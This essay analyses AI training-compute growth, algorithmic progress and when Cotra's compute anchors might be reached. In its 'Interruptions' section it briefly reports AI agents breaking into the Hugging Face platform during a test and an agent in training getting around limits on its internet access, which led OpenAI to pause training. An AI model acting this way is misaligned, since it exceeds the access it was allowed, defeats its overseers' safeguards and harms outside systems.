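These numbers depend on a large extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 runs in the comparison used over 100,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have kept up for longer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had already checked whether newer methods scale better and judged the effect negligible. But models became newer and larger at the same time, so an experiment can separate the two effects more easily than historical data can.

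If the result holds, forecasts that assume steady algorithmic progress from 2020 may overstate the gains. The Transformer dates from 2017, so a requirement stated in 2020 algorithms already includes its 352-fold advantage, and the other changes multiply to less than ten. On this account, new designs and the Chinchilla rule made Cotra's requirement at most about ten times smaller by 2023, while a steady threefold gain each year would have made it 27 times smaller. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, so the total reduction was probably larger than tenfold.

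It also means that the factors in the DeepMind calculation aren't independent. Mixture-of-experts models become about 63% more efficient a year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays fixed at twofold. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from larger training runs, and would stop if those runs stopped growing.

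### Finding better algorithms takes hardware too

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes far more compute than training the final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other preliminary training took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10% for the training runs that produced its public models.

Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Small experiments can hide a valuable method or make a useless one look good. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that seemed promising in small models but not in large ones.

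How much this matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI developers respond when the price of researchers changes relative to the price of chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

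Past rates of algorithmic progress are weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve without more hardware, because every measurement so far comes from years when developers were rapidly getting more chips to experiment on.

### Can longer reasoning replace training?

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did about as well on hard science and mathematics questions as ordinary models would have done with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as being as big as the one from the Transformer on at least some tests.

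Some of the computation moves from training the model to using it. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third as much arithmetic. If the smaller model has to write more than three times as many tokens to match the larger one, each answer takes more computation. This hardly matters if the goal is to solve one important scientific problem, but if the model is meant to do half the world's paid work, the extra computation could exceed what was saved in training.

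Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Reasoning doesn't remove the need for a large training run, either. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, and that the method became useful only with models around the size of GPT-4. The measured benefit is only about one order of magnitude, on tests whose answers are easy to check. On its own, a gain of that size would reduce a requirement of 10^35 FLOP only to 10^34.

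### How much does AI speed up the research?

AI companies now use their own models to look for better algorithms. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI finds that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

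It is harder to say how much faster the research is going. Technical workers surveyed by METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and in early 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them less productive.

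Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity might not double the pace of research, because experiments still need compute. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input contributes in proportion to its share of the cost, the fourfold gain would multiply total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any more staff or hardware. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models can help find better algorithms. In their model, this loop sustains itself if

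return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index makes research at least about 15% more productive.

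Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If AI has made research four times as productive since then, each point corresponds to a 9% gain in productivity, well below the threshold.

The margin depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is higher and the threshold falls to about 9%. At tenfold, it falls to 7%, below the reported gain. But if the fourfold gain applies only to researchers' own work, it is worth 3% per point. AI therefore probably isn't causing self-sustaining acceleration yet, but the effect of each point seems to be growing.

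Even if AI eventually does all the research, it will still have to test its ideas. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers would be limited by how well they could divide the work and combine the results. Ho also expects a shortage of compute to slow them, but gives about a 15% chance that algorithms would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. That would reduce a remaining requirement of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^27, which a site like Colossus 2 could perform in about a month.

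## If growth slows, is the scale still reached within decades?

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. How long it takes to get from there to a larger run depends only on the target and on how fast compute grows:

years needed = log(target ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

A training run of 10^32 FLOP, for example, would use 200,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that scale in 13 years.

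The table applies the formula to three targets. Training runs have recently grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, total installed computing power would eventually grow at the same rate, and so would the largest training run if it used a constant share of the chips. The slowest rate, 1.49-fold, is the yearly gain in computing power per dollar that Epoch AI measures. This rate would apply if nobody ever spent more on a training run than xAI spent on Grok 4.

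None of these rates is a forecast. The first three rows hold algorithms fixed at their 2025 level, and the last combines the slowest rate with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms.

| Yearly growth | To 10^30 FLOP | To 10^32 FLOP | To 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent training runs) | 5 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2.5-fold (new chip capacity) | 8 years | 13 years | 21 years |
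| 1.49-fold (better chips, flat spending) | 19 years | 31 years | 48 years |
| 1.49-fold, with algorithms improving 3-fold | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years |

Even with growth of 2.5-fold a year, developers would reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2046. With flat spending, they would reach 10^30 in 2044, 10^32 in 2056 and 10^35 in 2073. The flat-spending dates assume that chips keep improving by 50% a year for up to 48 years, which is a strong assumption.

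Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so they need converting first. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute required fell 243-fold by 2025. Her medium-horizon anchor then drops from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32, the middle column. Her long-horizon anchor drops to 4 × 10^35 and her evolution anchor to 4 × 10^38. With flat spending, these would take 52 and 69 years to reach.

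Each date in the flat-spending row would come about four and a half years earlier if somebody used all of a site like Colossus 2 for 100 days in late 2026.

### Epoch AI's projection from 2022

In 2022, Epoch AI studied the same question by simulating how the growth of compute might slow. It used the data behind *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers over a hundred notable models going back to 1952. Training compute had doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months since. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI used the simulation to estimate when growth would return to the slower rate.

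The answer depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. In a pessimistic scenario, the price of computing takes 12 years to fall tenfold and the fast trend lasts another eight years. In an optimistic one, the price takes four years to fall that far and the trend lasts another 18. Epoch AI gave the pessimistic scenario a weight of 75%, the optimistic one 5%, and one in between 20%. It then ran 10,000 simulations that left out algorithmic progress.

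| Cotra's anchors | Date compute passes it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median, about 2 × 10^34 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

So far the projection has been too low. Its central figure for the largest training run of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used more than three times the top of that range and had already reached the bottom of the range for 2030.

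The middle date still looks reasonable. To get from Grok 4 to the median anchor by August 2046, compute has to grow 2.3-fold a year, slightly slower than chip sales are growing now. The last date is harder to believe. Epoch AI's central path is still rising about 1.8-fold a year in the 2070s, so even if chips kept improving 49% a year, spending on the largest run would have to rise 20% a year. With the same chip improvement but flat spending from Grok 4 onwards, a run of 10^41 FLOP would not be possible until about 2108. Epoch AI described its figures as projections, not predictions, partly because Moore's law might break down within a few decades.

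### If algorithms slow down too

The bottom row of the first table is probably too optimistic. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they are unlikely to keep improving algorithms threefold a year if their supply of chips hardly grows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

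time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, usually within months.

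Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can only happen if the two growth rates are proportional. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the horizon's, because developers have less new compute for training and make less progress on algorithms.

The model predicts that among language models with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope is the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they corrected for differences in how well each model's size suited its training data. The lines flattened a little at the top, which would make future progress slower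 than the model assumes. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute to 2030, in which growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

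Under the same rule, algorithmic progress also slows in the flat-spending row. Compute there grows 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is about a quarter of the growth rate on a log scale. The yearly gain from algorithms therefore falls from threefold to 1.3-fold, also the rate Cotra assumed in 2020. The three targets then take 11, 18 and 28 years, more than twice as long as in the bottom row but much less time than with no algorithmic progress.

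The model assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. It therefore rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without more chips. If researchers' labour also matters, and the number of human or AI researchers keeps growing, a chip shortage would slow progress less. The model's assumption of steady growth up to now is also questionable. Astral Codex Ten sees the time horizon trend speeding up around 2024, when developers learned to let models reason for longer. If one new method could cause that without a matching jump in compute, progress depends less closely on compute than the model implies.

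### What happens when the money stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, examines what happens when the next training system costs more than anybody will pay. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, including buildings and networks. OpenAI's Abilene site was due to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs keep rising at that rate, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay describes as borderline plausible. A 2030 system will cost $770 billion, which it describes as out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

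Between 2022 and 2028, the compute of the leading systems would grow about 2,000-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Once budgets stop rising, compute would grow only as computing gets cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until around 2050.

The essay predicts that systems in 2028 will train models with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, it reaches 10^30 FLOP in about 2037, 10^32 in about 2050 and 10^35 in about 2071. The few extra years of fast growth mean that 10^30 is reached about seven years earlier than in the flat-spending row, even though chips improve a little more slowly afterwards.

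Training data could make the slowdown worse. Mixture-of-experts models get more out of each FLOP but need more text. According to a study the essay cites, a model that uses one in 32 of its experts at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. The essay considers 240 tokens per parameter plausible for such a model. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, almost three times the text on the public web. Developers can repeat their data about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. But a run of 10^32 FLOP would need about 63 quadrillion tokens, more than repetition could supply.

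Reasoning training might not fill the gap. The essay cites experiments in which models with this training did better than the original models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many, somewhere between eight and 400 depending on the test. Perhaps the training mostly helps a model find answers it could already produce. That was a reasonable worry in early 2025, when reasoning models had succeeded mainly in mathematics and programming contests. It is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

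Several readers thought the essay overestimated the slowdown. One, who counted chips instead of dollars, expected chip production to keep growing about 1.3-fold a year and the hardware to improve 1.2-fold a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22. Sellers could also cut their profit margins. The author replied that removing all avoidable margins would lower the cost of a training system by at most 60%, saving less than three years.

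Another reader thought that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take a while to learn to use the hardware they have.

The essay's schedule for the hardware has held up. Colossus 2 already has more computing power than the essay's forecast for the Abilene site. The condition about commercial success matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year by August 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer seems far-fetched. A $770 billion system in 2030 still seems far-fetched, because its cost would equal most of the world's spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

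### Do these forecasts just assume that chips keep improving?

Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra's model was a wrapper around Moore's law applies to all of this. If it is right, the model's elaborate set of six anchors matters less than a growth rate that Cotra spent far less time on.

The table partly supports this. Changing only the growth rate moves the 10^35 target from 12 years away to 48. But at fivefold growth, raising the target from 10^30 to 10^35 adds only seven years.

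Cotra's forecast depends on more than Moore's law. By Nostalgebraist's own account, her model still gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if the price of computing never falls again, compared with 78% on her assumptions. Growing budgets and better algorithms also increase effective compute, and some of her anchors are low enough to require little growth.

Astral Codex Ten replies that Moore's law mattered little, because AI seems likely to reach human level before the law breaks down. That is itself a forecast, so it can't settle the argument yet. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that Nostalgebraist had pointed out, almost in passing, how little evidence Cotra had for her rate of algorithmic progress, the number that made her dates wrong. It concludes that Nostalgebraist blamed the wrong number but was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

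*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the objection more specifically. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, although over the previous decade it had halved only about every 3.5 years. The comment gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic. Like Hobbhahn, it objects to her use of single values, and it concludes that her dates should be later and more spread out.

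If price-performance doubled every 3.5 years, reaching 10^30 with flat spending would take 38 years, 10^32 would take 62 and 10^35 would take 97. "Within decades" would then be a stretch for the middle target and wrong for the highest. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than either side expected, but a few years of fast growth can't show how chips will improve over the next fifty.

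A chip industry worker who read that comment doubted that chips can keep improving if budgets don't grow. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. On those trends, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. He estimated that keeping factories at a constant share of the economy would slow progress about sixfold, so a doubling that now takes 3.5 years would take about 20. At that pace, getting from Grok 4 to 10^30 FLOP with flat spending would take more than two centuries.

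Another reader replied that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That weakens the calculation, but chip buyers still pay for the research and factories that make the next generation better. The 1.49-fold rate therefore comes from years of booming sales, and it may not hold if spending is flat.

### Interruptions

Growth could also stop suddenly. Suppose investors lose faith in AI, and spending on the largest run falls by 80% and stays there. With chips improving 49% a year, developers would be back to the same amount of compute in four years. They could keep using the chips they already own, so their largest possible run might not shrink at first. A collapse would do more lasting harm if chipmakers responded by cancelling new factories.

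A war or blockade around Taiwan would reduce the supply of new AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors there. Existing chips elsewhere would still run, but they wouldn't be enough for the larger targets. At 40% utilisation, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about four years to perform 10^30 FLOP, even if one developer had them all. Replacing TSMC's factories would probably take longer than the usual four or five years, because many companies would compete for the same equipment and engineers.

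People could also choose to slow down. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By November, however, Epoch AI was testing a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

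Pauses like these barely affect when the hardware becomes available. Factories keep making chips while a developer isn't training, so a company that stopped for a year could come back to a much larger stock. OpenAI had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its rivals could keep training. To delay the hardware, governments or companies would have to limit the building of chips and data centres, and most of the large buyers would have to take part.

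### A delay or a ceiling?

Most interruptions to growth would only delay the dates. If growth stops for five years and then resumes at its old rate, every figure in the table rises by five. A permanent ceiling would keep developers from ever reaching a target above it.

Conventional silicon does seem to have a limit. If spending stays flat and chips improve 49% a year, they would reach Ho and colleagues' estimated energy limit after about 19 years, roughly when the largest training run reached 10^30 FLOP. The 31- and 48-year timelines in the table therefore require another kind of hardware or bigger budgets.

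Electricity costs put the larger compute targets at risk. At the central estimate of the limit and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone for 10^32 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $10 billion, which a large company could pay today. For 10^35 FLOP, it would cost $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of annual world output. Training entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, if that is possible, would reduce this to about $600 billion.

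Better algorithms would also lower the cost. Gains of just 1.3-fold a year would cut the compute requirement about 2,600-fold over 30 years, reducing the cost from $10 trillion to about $4 billion. A target of 10^35 FLOP would therefore stay out of reach permanently only if progress in algorithms also nearly stopped, or if people decided not to build the system and kept to that decision.
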